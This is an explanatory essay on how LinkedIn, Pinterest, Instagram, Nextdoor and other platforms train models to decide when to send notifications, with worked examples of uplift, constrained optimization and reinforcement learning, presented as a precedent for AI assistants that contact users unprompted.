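# Engagement-optimized notifications as a precedent for AI assistants that learn when to interrupt

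## How platforms decide whether to send a notification

A push notification is a short message that appears on a phone or computer even when the app that sent it is not open. Users have to allow these messages and can block them later. Social networks, learning apps and video platforms send them mainly to bring people back. Notifications from Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app, reach nearly a billion people, according to *PushDualGen* (2026), a paper on one of the company's recommendation models.

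Over the past decade, the larger platforms have trained models to decide whether to send a particular user a notification at a particular moment. This choice is the send decision, and the trained model or hand-written rule that makes it is a notification policy. Companies that build AI assistants face the same choice once an assistant can contact its user unprompted. Years of published results on notification systems show what happens when a company tunes the send decision to increase how much people use its product. Several of these systems sent fewer notifications than the rules they replaced, so such tuning may not always lead to too many interruptions.

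### From candidate message to training data

When someone shares an article on LinkedIn, the share creates a candidate notification, which the platform could send to many people. *Push Notifications*, Yan's survey of published systems, explains that LinkedIn always lets private messages and connection requests through but filters the rest, including shares. To find possible recipients for a share, the software looks for people who have recently reacted to the sharer's updates or are likely to interact with the sharer elsewhere on the site.

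By then the share is competing with hundreds of other possible notifications for the same user. *Generative Sequential Notification Optimization via Multi-Objective Decision Transformers* (Ocejo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes how LinkedIn chooses among them. LinkedIn's software gathers each user's candidates into batches and evaluates them at fixed intervals. A ranking model scores them and keeps only the best one. A separate model then decides whether to send it, using inputs including how many notifications the user has had in the past few hours, how long ago they last visited and what the message is about. This model can push the message to the phone, show a badge on the app icon, or do nothing.

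A decision not to send a notification need not be final. *Multi-objective Optimization of Notifications Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Prabhakar, Yuan and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier LinkedIn system that discarded unsent messages from the near-real-time stream but queued those from the offline stream to reconsider later.

If the platform sends the notification, the user opens it, dismisses it, ignores it or, occasionally, turns notifications off. The software logs the reaction when it arrives, often after a delay. *Using Machine Learning to Build a Delightful Notification Experience*, by Pesavento, Mandliya and Akbar of the chat platform Discord, depicts the process as a loop in which logged reactions are used to train the next version of the policy.

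The contents of the log limit what a model can learn. At Twitter, O'Brien, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Should I send this notification?*, had data on which notifications users received and whether they opened them, but not on the moments when the system sent nothing. Such a log cannot directly show what a user would have done without a notification. The usual remedy is to randomize some decisions. For one week, Ocejo and colleagues had the software depart at random from the existing policy for 2% of LinkedIn users, and they trained the new policy on the resulting data.

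### How many, when, which and to whom

A notification system can learn how many messages to send a user, when to send them, which message to send, and who should receive it. Nextdoor, a social network for neighbourhoods, illustrates how these decisions work together. Under its old rule, it notified more people as a post drew reactions, choosing them roughly at random from those eligible.

Jayasurya, in *Nextdoor Notifications*, describes the replacement. One model predicts how likely a particular neighbour is to click an email or tap a push notification about a particular post, and the system uses this prediction to match messages to recipients. Another model sets a weekly budget for each neighbour, based on their opens, clicks and unsubscriptions. Because posts arrive throughout the week, the system cannot compare them all before deciding which to send. It therefore gives each neighbour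 a personal threshold and sends only posts that score above it. At first the engineers set the threshold using the previous week's scores, so for someone with a budget of five messages, it was the fifth-highest score. Outages and outlier scores distorted these thresholds, so the engineers switched to a feedback controller. Once a day, it compares the number of messages sent over the past seven days with the budget and raises the threshold if there were too many.

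In tests against the old rule, click rates rose by up to 40%, tap rates rose by up to 23%, and 8% more neighbours were active each day. The volume was the same, so the gain came from matching posts to people better. These tests could not show whether the budgets were right.

Other platforms use learning for different parts of the decision. Duolingo, the language-learning app, uses an algorithm to choose the wording of its reminders but not their timing. In *A Self-Triggered Agentic Push Recommendation System*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) train a system for the Chinese video app Douyin that decides whether and when to send a notification, but not what it contains. Instagram uses models to decide who gets a notification, when, and with what content, according to Meta's *A new ranking framework for better notification quality on Instagram* (2025). An algorithm that picks only the wording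 doesn't affect how many notifications are sent, so a charge of over-sending can apply only where a system learns how many to send or whether to send one at all.

### What companies measure and how they train

An engagement metric is a measure of use that a platform tries to raise. The most common is daily active users (DAU), the number of people who use the product on a given day. On a platform as large as Kuaishou, even a gain of a fraction of a percent is valuable. *HGenPush* (2026), another paper on Kuaishou's notifications, reports typical gains from a new model, with DAU up 0.181%, click-through rate up 1.577%, and time in the app up 0.148%.

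Open rate is the share of sent notifications that users open, and reachability is the share or number of users who still allow notifications. Open rate can mislead because it is a ratio. *A Dirty Dozen* (Dmitriev, Gupta and colleagues, 2017) describes how Microsoft moved a block of links higher up the MSN home page and saw the block's click rate fall by 40%. Clicks had risen by 74%, but the page had displayed the block three times as often. Conversely, a notification policy that withholds the messages users are least likely to open can raise the open rate without increasing the number of opens.

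Companies test a new policy with an A/B test, in which software randomly assigns users to the old version or the new one. Because nothing else differs systematically between the groups, any real difference in the metrics must come from the change. When Ocejo and colleagues gave their new policy to 2% of LinkedIn users for a week, visits rose by 0.72% while the number of notifications fell by 1.68%. They also tracked click rate as a guardrail metric, a measure that a change must not worsen beyond a set limit, and it did not change significantly. On Microsoft's search engine Bing, the guardrail is usually page load time. Relying on a single target is risky. Kohavi, Tang and Xu (2020), in *Introduction and Motivation*, the opening chapter of a textbook on such experiments, note that a search company that looked only at revenue could end up covering its site with ads.

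The simplest training method in use is the bandit, an algorithm that repeatedly picks among options and learns from the response to each pick. Duolingo's options are message templates, and the reward is the learner's engagement. Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a policy to maximize reward summed over a sequence of decisions, so a message that the user opens today can still count as a mistake if it makes them less likely to open later ones. Twitter's version discounted future opens. With a discount factor of 0.9, for example, an open ten notifications from now is worth about 35% as much as one now. A factor of zero gives a myopic policy, which counts only the immediate response. O'Brien and colleagues prove that such a policy always sends the notification.

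Uplift is the change in a user's behaviour that sending a message causes. Meta (2022) defines it for Instagram as the probability that a user is active if the message is sent, minus the probability that they are active if the software drops it. Suppose Ana would open Instagram on 95 days out of 100 without a message and on 96 with one, while Ben would open it on 20 days without and 30 with. A model that predicts clicks will tend to pick Ana, who would usually open the app anyway, but the uplift from messaging Ben is ten times as large. Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same message, so Meta's engineers dropped eligible messages at random, with a probability of one half, and trained a model on the difference.

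### Silence as an action, and who pays for a message

When someone opens a feed, they have asked to see something, and the software only has to choose what. Pesavento and colleagues exclude feeds from their account of notification channels because the user goes to a feed, whereas a notification comes to the user. The sender of a notification also has less information about what the user wants. Yan points out that a search query shows what a person wants and the page they are browsing gives a hint, but a push notification is often based only on a guess. Even the best message available may therefore be worse than none, so O'Brien and colleagues treat sending nothing as an extra action, one that most recommender systems lack.

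How often a platform sends notifications depends on what each one costs it, and one more costs almost nothing. Computing power is a real expense at this scale, but in Zhang and colleagues' system the heavy computation is in ranking content and repeatedly checking whether it is a good moment to notify each user. Interruptions take users' time and effort and distract them, but no log records these effects directly. Jayasurya writes that sending more notifications "can drastically boost overall engagement metrics in the short term", but warns that with too many, even the most interested neighbours will unsubscribe or delete the app, and will then probably miss important local news.

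So the platform does eventually bear some of the harm from its notifications. Engineers can account for that harm earlier by including it in the reward. LinkedIn's reward includes a penalty for notification volume. The formula for Douyin takes the user's activity and subtracts a weighted term for harm, by which Zhang and colleagues mean the user disabling notifications. Under a formula like that, a user's irritation lowers the reward only if they disable notifications or use the app less.

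### Responding, tolerating, endorsing

People respond to a notification when they open it, and they tolerate notifications when they leave them switched on. They endorse a notification if, having thought about it, they would choose to get it. A user's endorsed volume is the number of interruptions they would choose on reflection. Platforms have detailed records of responses and can see tolerance in the permission settings, but they have to infer endorsement.

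Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, explain how that inference goes wrong. They give the example of a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host may conclude that the guest would like a refill, when the guest is hoping someone will take the bowl away. In their mathematical model, a user has an impulsive side and a reflective side. Each item in a stream has some probability of tempting the impulsive side, and whenever it does, the user continues to the next item, whether or not the reflective side wants to stop. A longer session can therefore mean better content or just more tempting content, and the platform can't tell which from the length alone. The platform in the model fails even though it aims only to make its users happy, because it assumes their behavior reflects what they want.

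The paper stresses that for some content, more use does mean more benefit. Its model describes browsing, where one item leads to the next, but extending it to notifications seems fair because opening a notification puts the user inside the app. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) found that young adults clearly distinguished the news content that tends to draw engagement from the content they thought an ideal feed should put first. This finding is also about feeds, though field studies have asked people about notifications too.

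Everything a platform can log is imperfect evidence that a user approves of a notification. The user may open it out of habit or because of a misleading headline, and O'Brien and colleagues concede that opening a notification doesn't guarantee that the user got any value from it. A notification the user ignores may have been useless, or the user may have read all they needed on the lock screen, as with a warning that a road is closed.

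Users who continue to allow notifications don't necessarily find them useful. Websites need the user's permission to send notifications in Google's browser Chrome, but fewer than 1% of these notifications get any interaction, according to Agarwal's *Reducing notification overload for a quieter browsing experience in Chrome*. Google responded with a feature that withdraws permission from sites that send many notifications and get little interaction. In its tests, the total number of clicks barely changed, so people had been putting up with many notifications that were of no use to them, or at least no use that showed in clicks.

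A disabled channel is a less clear sign of what the user wants than it seems. The Chrome feature that Çıtak (2025) reported in October can close a channel without any decision by the user, although Chrome informs them and they can reopen it. Even a deliberate opt-out is hard to interpret. The Nextdoor neighbour who unsubscribes because of the volume may have wanted a few of the messages very much, but the platform can't tell which ones from a switch that covers them all.

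An AI assistant that can start a conversation also has to decide whether to speak or stay silent. Its maker can most easily count replies, return visits and renewed subscriptions. If the maker tunes the assistant's proactivity, meaning how it acts or speaks without being asked, to increase those counts, will the number of interruptions settle near the number users would endorse or at the most they will tolerate?

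## LinkedIn: sending fewer messages while limiting lost visits

In July 2015 LinkedIn conceded that it sent its members too much email. A spokesperson wrote on the company's blog that it had already cut emails by 40% and that complaints had fallen by half. The changes included sending one weekly digest to members who had been getting many connection requests and combining updates from discussion groups into single emails, according to The Independent's *LinkedIn responds to complaints about too many emails*. By November the company said it had cut emails by more than 50% and complaints had fallen by 65%, Social Media Today reported.

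If emails fell by 40% and complaints by 50%, complaints per email fell by about a sixth. On the November figures, the drop was about 30%. Either LinkedIn had removed the emails that annoyed people most, or each remaining email annoyed people less once there were fewer of them. Both explanations imply that a lot of the earlier email did disproportionate harm.

LinkedIn published no figure for the effect on visits, so the removed emails may have been bringing back many members or hardly any. The company also didn't say how many emails a typical member received before or after the cut, and without a control group nobody can tell what else affected complaints. A fall in complaints also doesn't show that members wanted the six emails that were left. Word to the Wise's *LinkedIn addresses frequency issues* (2015) argues that the problem had always been how much of the email was unwanted, not the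 total amount.

LinkedIn had reasons to send fewer emails that its usage figures would not have shown. Fortune (2015) noted that a search for "LinkedIn email" returned page after page of advice on stopping it. That autumn, the company agreed to pay $13 million to settle a class action over its emails, according to The Independent. The episode is therefore weak evidence that a company watching only its engagement metrics would have corrected itself.

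The November announcement introduced Air Traffic Controller, software that decides which messages reach a member, when, and by which channel. At first it applied daily and monthly limits and combined several connection requests into one email. It also held back emails about things a logged-in member had probably already seen, according to The Next Web's *LinkedIn is working harder to send you less email* (2015). In a post quoted by Social Media Today, LinkedIn's engineers later explained that excessive notifications hurt the company because members complain, disable notifications and use the app less. LinkedIn was still running its notification models through Air Traffic Controller in 2025, at about 100,000 requests a second, according to Ocejo and colleagues.

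### Email as a constrained optimization problem

A fixed limit doesn't account for which emails are worth sending. *Email Volume Optimization at LinkedIn* (2016), by Gupta, Liang and colleagues, describes a method that does. It treats email as a constrained optimization problem, minimizing the expected number of emails while keeping other quantities within set limits. According to *Reinforcement Learning-based Product Delivery Frequency Control* (2020), these limits set a minimum for good user experience and a maximum for bad. A 2017 extension added site-wide measures such as the number of active users.

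*Active user message diet* (Gupta and Liang, 2020), a LinkedIn patent filed in June 2016, describes how to find the fewest messages that will meet a target for member activity while keeping expected complaints (unsubscribes and spam reports) within a limit. One model predicts how likely a set of messages is to make a member active, and another predicts how many complaints it will cause. Both learn from past messages, with separate weights for each combination of message type and member characteristics, so the same type of email can be worth sending to only some members.

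Suppose LinkedIn has five batches of 1,000 emails ready to send, with these predictions:

| Batch | Extra visits | Complaints | Visits minus 10 × complaints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invitation reminders | 100 | 8 | 20 |
| Job alerts | 80 | 1 | 70 |
| News about connections | 70 | 2 | 50 |
| Group digests | 50 | 1 | 40 |
| Course suggestions | 20 | 0 | 20 |

Sending every email would bring 320 visits and 12 complaints. The company is willing to lose 120 of those visits, so it needs at least 200, and it will accept at most 4 complaints. The smallest mailing that meets both limits is the job alerts, the news about connections and the group digests. These 3,000 emails bring exactly 200 visits and 4 complaints. The three batches are also the only ones that score above 30 in the last column.

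The combined score counts both how much an email adds to visits and how much of the complaint allowance it uses, which avoids the problems of ranking the batches by either measure alone. Ranking by visits would put the invitation reminders first, even though they cause twice the permitted number of complaints by themselves. If LinkedIn ranked by complaints instead, it would start with the course suggestions, which bother nobody but bring hardly anyone back. It would then have to add the job alerts, the digests and the news about connections to reach 200 visits, for a total of 4,000 emails.

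The weighted sum follows from the constraints. Let *v* be the visits and *c* the complaints expected from an email, and let *x* be the probability of sending it. LinkedIn wants to minimize the sum of *x* over all emails while keeping the sum of *vx* above the floor and the sum of *cx* below the ceiling. These limits apply to totals, so complaints from one email leave less room for complaints from others. A standard technique, Lagrangian duality, replaces each limit with a weight, *a* for a visit and *b* for a complaint, both measured in emails. The software can then minimize the sum of *x*(1 − *av* + *bc*) one email at a time, by sending each email for which *av* − *bc* is greater than 1. Dividing by *a* gives the rule in the table, which is to send when *v* − (*b*/*a*)*c* is greater than 1/*a*. Here *b*/*a* is 10, so one complaint cancels out ten visits, and 1/*a* is 30 visits per thousand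 emails.

The prices also make the method practical for hundreds of millions of members. LinkedIn's *A Multi-Objective Optimization Problem*, the documentation for its optimization software, explains that the system can apply the prices from an earlier solution to new messages as they arrive. This works only while the new messages have scores similar to those of the old ones, so engineers regularly solve the full problem again.

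### When visits became the objective

The same documentation describes a formulation that reverses the 2016 one by maximizing visits, subject to a cap on the number of emails, a cap on how many members disable them, and a minimum number of clicks. The rule for each email is still a threshold on a weighted sum. But better predictions now let LinkedIn get more visits from the same allowance of emails, rather than the same number of visits from fewer emails.

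Later systems mostly follow the second pattern. LinkedIn's engine for marketing emails maximizes value for the company while keeping weekly unsubscriptions below a fixed number, according to *Neural Optimization with Adaptive Heuristics for Intelligent Marketing System* (2024). A survey of such methods, *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), describes the general problem as maximizing predicted utility within caps on users and channels and an overall budget.

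LinkedIn has published A/B test results for several notification systems built since 2016. Each percentage below is relative to the system in the second column, so the gains can't be added together.

| System | Compared with | Visits | Notifications sent | Opt-outs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personalized daily cap | One cap for everyone | +1.39% | +1.64% | No significant change |
| Looser caps set by hand | One cap for everyone | +1.31% | +6.62% | +9.23% |
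| Survival model | Sending immediately | +1.86% | Not reported | Not reported |
| Offline RL | Survival model | +0.30% | −3.49% | −4.37% |
| Multi-objective RL | Predictions with a tuned threshold | +0.24% | −1.73% | Not reported |
| Decision Transformer | Multi-objective RL | +0.72% | −1.68% | Not reported |

The first two rows come from *Personalized Treatment Selection using Causal Heterogeneity* (Tu, Basu and colleagues, 2019). LinkedIn had capped every member's daily notifications at the same number. For two weeks, engineers randomly assigned different caps to a small sample of members, then grouped members by how the caps affected their visits. They chose a cap for each group to maximize visits, subject to limits on disabled notifications and on the drop in click rate. For comparison, they also set caps by hand based on how often members visited.

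In this case optimization increased the number of notifications, but far more selectively than the looser caps did. The looser caps brought almost the same gain in visits but needed four times as many extra notifications and led members to disable notifications more often. A company would have seen little difference between the two approaches if it had looked only at visits and not at the guardrail metric for disabled notifications.

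### Learning to wait

LinkedIn uses the survival model to decide when to send messages that aren't urgent, such as a reminder of a colleague's birthday. These messages raise the number on the app's badge. *A State Transition Model for Mobile Notifications via Survival Analysis* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) borrows a method that medical researchers use to estimate the time until an event such as a heart attack, and applies it to the time until a member's next visit. LinkedIn often sends a second notification before the member has responded to the first. The model then records that the member had not yet returned after the first, which avoids crediting a later visit to the wrong message.

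The model uses these waiting times to estimate how much a notification would raise the probability that a member visits within the next four hours. It assumes that the chance a member has still not returned after *t* hours is e^(−λt^α), where a larger λ means a quicker return. The value of α estimated from LinkedIn's data was below 1, so the longer a member has been away since the last notification, the less likely they are to return unprompted in the next few hours.

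If α is 0.5, and λ is 0.1 without a new notification and 0.12 with one, a notification sent right after the previous one raises the chance of a visit within four hours from 18.1% to 21.3%. One sent 60 hours after the previous one raises it from 2.5% to 21.3%. Under this model, notifications therefore add more when they are spaced out, even though the formula contains no penalty for frequency.

The deployed rule divides this uplift by the member's chance of visiting anyway, which favours people who visit less, and sends when the result passes a threshold. Besides the gain over immediate sending, the week-long test found 0.67% more visits than under a simple rule that sent a notification only when the badge count was at most one. Click rates rose in both comparisons. Another model had already filtered out messages that few people would click, so this one set the timing. The test can't show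 whether members were interrupted less without figures for notification volume or opt-outs.

The threshold was slow to tune because engineers had to run live tests that took one to three weeks. With a threshold of zero, the system would send a notification whenever doing so made a visit even slightly more likely. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Notifications*, Yuan, Muralidharan and colleagues (2022) replaced the threshold with a policy trained with reinforcement learning. The reward was a visit before the next decision, and later visits counted for less.

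The policy was trained offline, from a fixed log of past decisions, and did not experiment on members during training. The log came from one week of partly random decisions for a small percentage of members. Learning from a log is unreliable because the policy may prefer actions that the log hardly covers. In a simulation, only 38 of 128 trained policies did better than the one that produced the data. The engineers therefore estimated each policy's performance from the log before choosing one to test on members.

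The policy sent 3.49% fewer notifications than its predecessor and still brought more visits, even though its reward counted only visits and included no penalty for sending. This is the strongest evidence in LinkedIn's record that engagement objectives don't always produce more interruptions. One likely reason is that an unsent message went back into a queue. Waiting did little harm, and the message could be more effective later, when the member had no unread notifications. Separate software handled messages that were about to expire.

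Members also used the "unfollow" option on notifications 4.37% less. Yuan and colleagues attribute this mainly to the lower volume, which is consistent with unfollows per notification falling by less than 1%. Members were annoyed less often, but each notification was about as likely to annoy them as before. The test lasted one week, and the engineers say that measuring effects over a year was not feasible.

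### Putting a price on each notification

Many notifications can't wait in a queue. For these, *Multi-objective Optimization of Notifications Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* describes a reward with three parts: the number of visits before the next decision, the predicted chance of a click, and a penalty for each notification sent. The company chooses a weight for each part and adds the weighted parts together. If a visit adds ten points and each notification sent subtracts one, a notification has to bring at least a tenth of an extra visit on average to offset its penalty, ignoring clicks and later effects.

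The penalty did not always reduce the number of notifications. LinkedIn tested two RL versions against its existing system, which compared a weighted sum of predicted visits and clicks with a threshold. The standard version sent 7.72% more notifications than the existing system. Visits did not change significantly, but the click rate fell by 7.79% and the number of people who visited at least once a week fell by 0.69%. Standard RL tends to overestimate the value of actions that are rare in the log, so the second version lowered its estimates for such actions. With the same kind of reward, it sent 1.73% fewer notifications than the existing system, and the number of weekly users rose by 0.18%.

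The extra volume in the first version was therefore a mistake even by LinkedIn's own standards, and the company found it through an A/B test. Poor estimates can cause over-sending, as can a poor objective. An A/B test will reveal the problem only if the extra messages also harm something the company measures.

The newest system, the Decision Transformer, learns to imitate past decisions that led to a given level of reward. Engineers then set a high target, such as a level that only 30% of past cases exceeded. Ocejo and colleagues found that most of the reduction in volume came from letting the model set a target suited to each member's situation. That change alone cut notifications by 1.18% without significantly affecting visits. They count a policy as better if it brings more visits with a similar number of notifications, or as many visits with fewer notifications.

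### Who set the exchange rate

None of these systems measured how many visits a complaint is worth. In the email example, the figure of ten came from the two limits the company set. Different limits would change the mailing even if the members and their preferences stayed the same. If the company raised the ceiling from 4 complaints to 10 and changed nothing else, the ceiling would no longer restrict the mailing, and a complaint would count for zero visits. The smallest mailing would then be the invitation reminders, the job alerts and 286 of the emails about connections. It would contain 2,286 emails instead of 3,000 but cause nearly 10 complaints instead of 4. If the company instead kept the ceiling at 4 and required 220 visits, it would have to send 4,000 emails.

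A system designed to keep complaints below a limit, rather than minimize them, gains nothing by preventing another complaint while it is under that limit. Because the limit applies to the site's total, a small group could receive most of the irritating messages without the site exceeding it.

With reinforcement learning, the engineers directly set the weights that trade off visits against notifications. They based the first weights on earlier experiments and analyses of how each metric related to the company's long-term goals. When they increased the weight on visits in offline tests, the trained policies sent more notifications. The Decision Transformer makes such changes easier because engineers can adjust its targets to suit business goals without retraining it.

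In LinkedIn's defence, somebody has to choose these numbers, and the company was unusually considerate in its 2016 design. The design minimized the number of emails, so every email counted as a drawback, including those to people who would never complain. LinkedIn's later volume penalties have a similar effect. LinkedIn also loses when members leave or switch notifications off, so the number of messages it is willing to send for an extra visit may be close to what members would choose.

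LinkedIn's published experiments couldn't establish whether members received the number of notifications they would choose, because members weren't asked. The abstract of a company talk, *Near Real Time AI Personalization for Notifications at LinkedIn* (2022), gives the aim as "to maximize member value", but the experiments measured visits, clicks, volume and, in some cases, opt-outs. The results are also reported as percentage changes, which don't show how many notifications anyone received, so even a policy that sent 3.49% fewer could have sent far more than members would choose.

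The RL policies and the Decision Transformer removed between 1.7% and 3.5% of notifications. LinkedIn made a much larger cut in 2015, removing more than half of its email when it changed its mind about how much was acceptable. The comparison is rough, because email and app notifications differ and each new policy was compared with one that engineers had already tuned.

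## Pinterest and Instagram: notifying the users most likely to be brought back

Pinterest is a site where people collect images, called Pins, on themed boards. Zhao's *Notification Volume Optimization @ Pinterest* dates the site's first machine-learned system for limiting messages to early 2016. The system gave each type of email, such as popular Pins or suggested boards, its own waiting period. A model predicted how likely a user was to click each type, and the higher the user ranked compared with everyone else, the sooner Pinterest could send that type again. Each day, the system chose from the types whose waiting period had run out and sent the one the user was most likely to click.

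This system did not set the total number of emails a user received. Someone eligible for three types of email, each with a 14-day wait, could get about three every two weeks, or four if another team added a new type. Extra emails usually bring some extra visits, so the new type could look successful in an A/B test even if its content was no better than the rest. Email volume could therefore grow without anyone deciding to increase it. Zhao, a technical lead at the company, says the engineers also had no clear reason to choose a 14-day wait over a 12-day one.

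The replacement gave each user a weekly budget of recommendation messages. Legal notices and messages from friends didn't count toward it, because Pinterest always sends those. A component called the pacer spread the budget over the week, so a user with a budget of three might get one recommendation each on Monday, Thursday and Saturday. On those days a ranking model picked the best one available. The software recalculated the budgets every couple of days. Engineers could now give both groups in a test the same number of messages and see whether better content alone made a difference.

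Zhao gives another reason for limiting volume besides the risk that annoyed users will unsubscribe or delete the app. If a company sends too many emails, providers such as Gmail may start putting them in the spam folder, where even people who like them won't see them.

### What a message adds

To set the budgets, Pinterest needed to know what a message was worth. The company wanted more daily active users, and someone who was going to visit anyway adds nothing to that count by clicking an email. "Why bother them?" Zhao asks. The team's first score was

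(1 − probability of visiting anyway) × probability of clicking.

Take three imaginary users:

| User | Chance of visiting anyway | Chance of clicking | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very active | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Casual | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Dormant | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.0095 |

The score ranks the casual user first, whereas a model that ranked people by clicks would put the very active user first. The casual user's score is three times the very active user's and about six times the dormant user's. In Pinterest's data, the score was highest for people who had been active on roughly 4 to 15 of the past 28 days.

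The score equals uplift if clicking and visiting unprompted are independent, meaning that knowing whether a user would have visited that day doesn't help predict whether they will click. The casual user has a 60% chance of staying away without a message. If sent one, they stay away only if they wouldn't have visited anyway and don't click, which has a probability of 0.6 × 0.9, or 54%. The message therefore raises the chance of a visit from 40% to 46%.

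Whether real users click a notification isn't independent of whether they would have visited anyway. Without a notification, the very active user stays away on 10 days in 100, and would click a notification on 20. If the two were independent, only two of those clicks would fall on days when the user would otherwise have stayed away. But if six do, the uplift is 0.06, as high as the casual user's. Zhao says the score penalized very active users too heavily, because notifications could still bring them back.

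The formula also estimated the value of a single message, while a weekly budget has to cover several. Three messages to the casual user add fewer than 0.18 visits, because the second is less likely to bring back someone who has just received the first. The formula had no term for unsubscribing either, so it could never show that a message would do more harm than good.

### Finding the value of one more message

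Pinterest replaced the score with a model that predicts a reward, such as activity on the site, from the user's characteristics and the number of messages they get in a week. The value of a fourth message is the predicted reward for four messages minus the predicted reward for three.

Zhao, Narita and colleagues describe Pinterest's system in *Notification Volume Control and Optimization System at Pinterest* (2018). According to Yan's survey, the engineers gathered data by randomly assigning each user a maximum number of messages per week. They then trained the model that predicts unsubscribing on the assigned maximum, not on the number of messages the user received. Someone who unsubscribes on Monday after one email gets no more that week, so training on received emails would make sending few emails look like a cause of unsubscribing.

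Another model predicts how active a person would be after unsubscribing, measured in the fifth week so that their habits have time to settle. For a user who gets *n* messages a week, the expected reward is

*q*(*n*) × *A*₀ + (1 − *q*(*n*)) × *A*(*n*),

where *q*(*n*) is the probability of unsubscribing, *A*₀ is the person's activity after unsubscribing, and *A*(*n*) is their activity if they stay subscribed.

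Suppose a user would visit on one day a week after unsubscribing, and the models predict the following:

| Messages per week | Chance of unsubscribing | Active days if still subscribed | Expected active days | Value of the last message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1% | 2.00 | 1.990 | – |
| 3 | 2% | 2.10 | 2.078 | +0.088 |
| 4 | 4% | 2.14 | 2.094 | +0.016 |
| 5 | 7% | 2.16 | 2.079 | −0.016 |

The fifth message would reduce the user's expected activity, even though people who stay subscribed visit slightly more when they get five. Pinterest stops sooner if it requires each message to add more than a minimum amount of expected activity. With a minimum of 0.05 active days, this user gets three messages. Pinterest chooses that minimum, just as LinkedIn chooses its limits on visits and complaints.

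This improves on counting clicks because the system can learn that a message will backfire, but it counts irritation only through lost activity. Suppose the same user would still visit on two days a week after unsubscribing. They are just as likely to unsubscribe as before, so presumably just as annoyed, but unsubscribing would now reduce their activity less. The fifth message becomes worth +0.014 active days, and without a minimum the system would send it.

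The model also learned to send fewer messages than the old system to people who had just joined, because in their first few days Pinterest knew too little about them to recommend anything good. It sent them more as their interests became clearer.

### Fewer messages overall, more for occasional visitors

Zhao reports that in tests against the old system, email volume fell by about 15% and the click rate rose by 20%. Push notifications fell by 5% and their click rate rose by 17%. Daily active users rose by about 2%. According to Yan, volume in the 2018 paper fell by 6% to 24%, click rates rose by 11% to 31%, and measures of site engagement rose by 1% to 3%. Zhao's figures fall within these ranges, except for the 5% cut in push notifications, which is slightly smaller.

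Total clicks seem to have risen along with the click rate. If the rate is clicks per message sent, 15% fewer emails with a 20% higher rate means about 2% more clicks, and the push figures imply about 11% more. According to Zhao, the gain in daily users was a tenth of the total that notifications contribute. That would make notifications responsible for about a fifth of Pinterest's daily users, so Pinterest risked losing many users if it cut the wrong notifications.

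Some users got more email and others got less, which the averages don't show. Yan reports that core users, who had saved a Pin on more than 4 of the past 28 days, received fewer emails, and their daily and weekly activity did not fall significantly. Marginal users, who had been active on one to three days, received more emails, clicked more and visited more. Zhao's charts, which compare the old and new systems at the same average volume, show that people who had almost entirely stopped visiting got less email, as did people who never opened their emails.

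Pinterest's new system is another case in which optimizing for engagement reduced the number of notifications overall, though people who looked at Pinterest two or three times a month received more.

### Instagram: comparing sending with not sending

Instagram started using uplift after trying a model that predicted clicks. One of its push notifications is a daily digest of stories the user can view. The model dropped digests that the user was unlikely to click, and the click rate rose significantly. But Meta found that a large portion of the remaining digests went to fairly active users, many of whom would have seen the stories anyway.

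The engineers couldn't simply stop sending digests to active users, since some of them might be active because of the digests. They needed to know each digest's uplift, which for user *i* they wrote as

*u*ᵢ = Pr(active | do(send)) − Pr(active | do(drop)).

The "do" means the software imposes the choice. Without it, the formula would compare days with a digest to days without one, and that comparison would be biased because the click model had been sending digests mainly to people who were already active. The engineers removed this bias by randomly dropping half of the eligible digests, and they trained a neural network on the results.

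Meta treated the rest as a budgeting problem. It assumed that every digest takes the same amount of computing and that the total is limited, so the best plan is to send the digests with the highest uplift first until the budget runs out. But digests, like Nextdoor's posts, arrive one at a time, so the system can't rank them together and needs a threshold instead. A fixed threshold didn't work well because the model's estimates drifted, which changed the share of digests sent.

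The engineers therefore converted each estimate into a rank between 0 and 1, based on the distribution of estimates. To send a fraction *r* of all digests, the system sends those with a rank of at least 1 − *r*. If *r* is 0.3, a digest goes out when its rank is 0.7 or higher.

This keeps the volume steady but ignores the size of the effect. Even if hardly any of the day's digests would change what anyone does, the top 30% still go out. The model determines who gets a digest, but Meta sets how many people do by choosing *r*. Meta was also budgeting to save computing power rather than its users' attention, although in this case it saved both.

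Meta says the new method sent substantially fewer digests than the click model with no decline in engagement, but gives no figures. The result implies that many of the old digests had not increased use of Instagram. *Incremental Recommendation via Causal Models* (2026) reports that a live service with tens of millions of users could similarly show fewer recommendations without weakening their effect. The Douyin system that Zhang and colleagues set out to replace also used uplift to plan how often to notify each user.

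Randomly dropping single digests measures the effect of one digest while the others keep coming. It doesn't measure how people would behave after months of getting fewer, which may be quite different. exde601e (2023), in *Analytics at Meta*, quotes a post by Meta data scientists about a Facebook experiment that sent some users only a few notifications for a year. Their use of Facebook fell at first, then slowly recovered and ended up above other users'. If that is typical, short tests overstate what notifications add, and even Pinterest's five-week measure may be too short.

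Instagram also didn't switch entirely from click prediction to uplift. Meta's *Instagram Notifications AI system*, a public description updated in December 2024, says the system orders notifications by estimated engagement, and the prediction it lists is how likely the user is to click.

### When every notification is about the same friend

In 2025 Meta described how training on engagement can make notifications repetitive, a problem that has little to do with how many are sent. Its models learn from measures such as clicks and time spent, so they favour whatever a person has responded to before. If you often open stories from one friend, Instagram may keep notifying you about that friend and ignore others you also like. If you enjoy both stories and reels, Instagram's short videos, you may hear only about stories because you opened those most recently. Meta acknowledges that this can "make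 notifications feel spammy" and lead people to turn them off.

Its remedy is a penalty for repetition. The final score of a candidate notification *c* is

Score(*c*) = *R*(*c*) × *D*(*c*),

where *R*(*c*) is the score from the existing engagement models and *D*(*c*) is a number between 0 and 1. To calculate *D*, the software compares the candidate with notifications it has recently sent, looking separately at things like the author and the part of Instagram it comes from:

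*D*(*c*) = (1 − *w*₁*p*₁) × (1 − *w*₂*p*₂) × … × (1 − *w*ₘ*p*ₘ).

In the basic version, each *p* is 1 if the candidate closely matches a recent notification in that respect and 0 if it doesn't. Each *w*, also between 0 and 1, sets how heavily the system penalizes a match.

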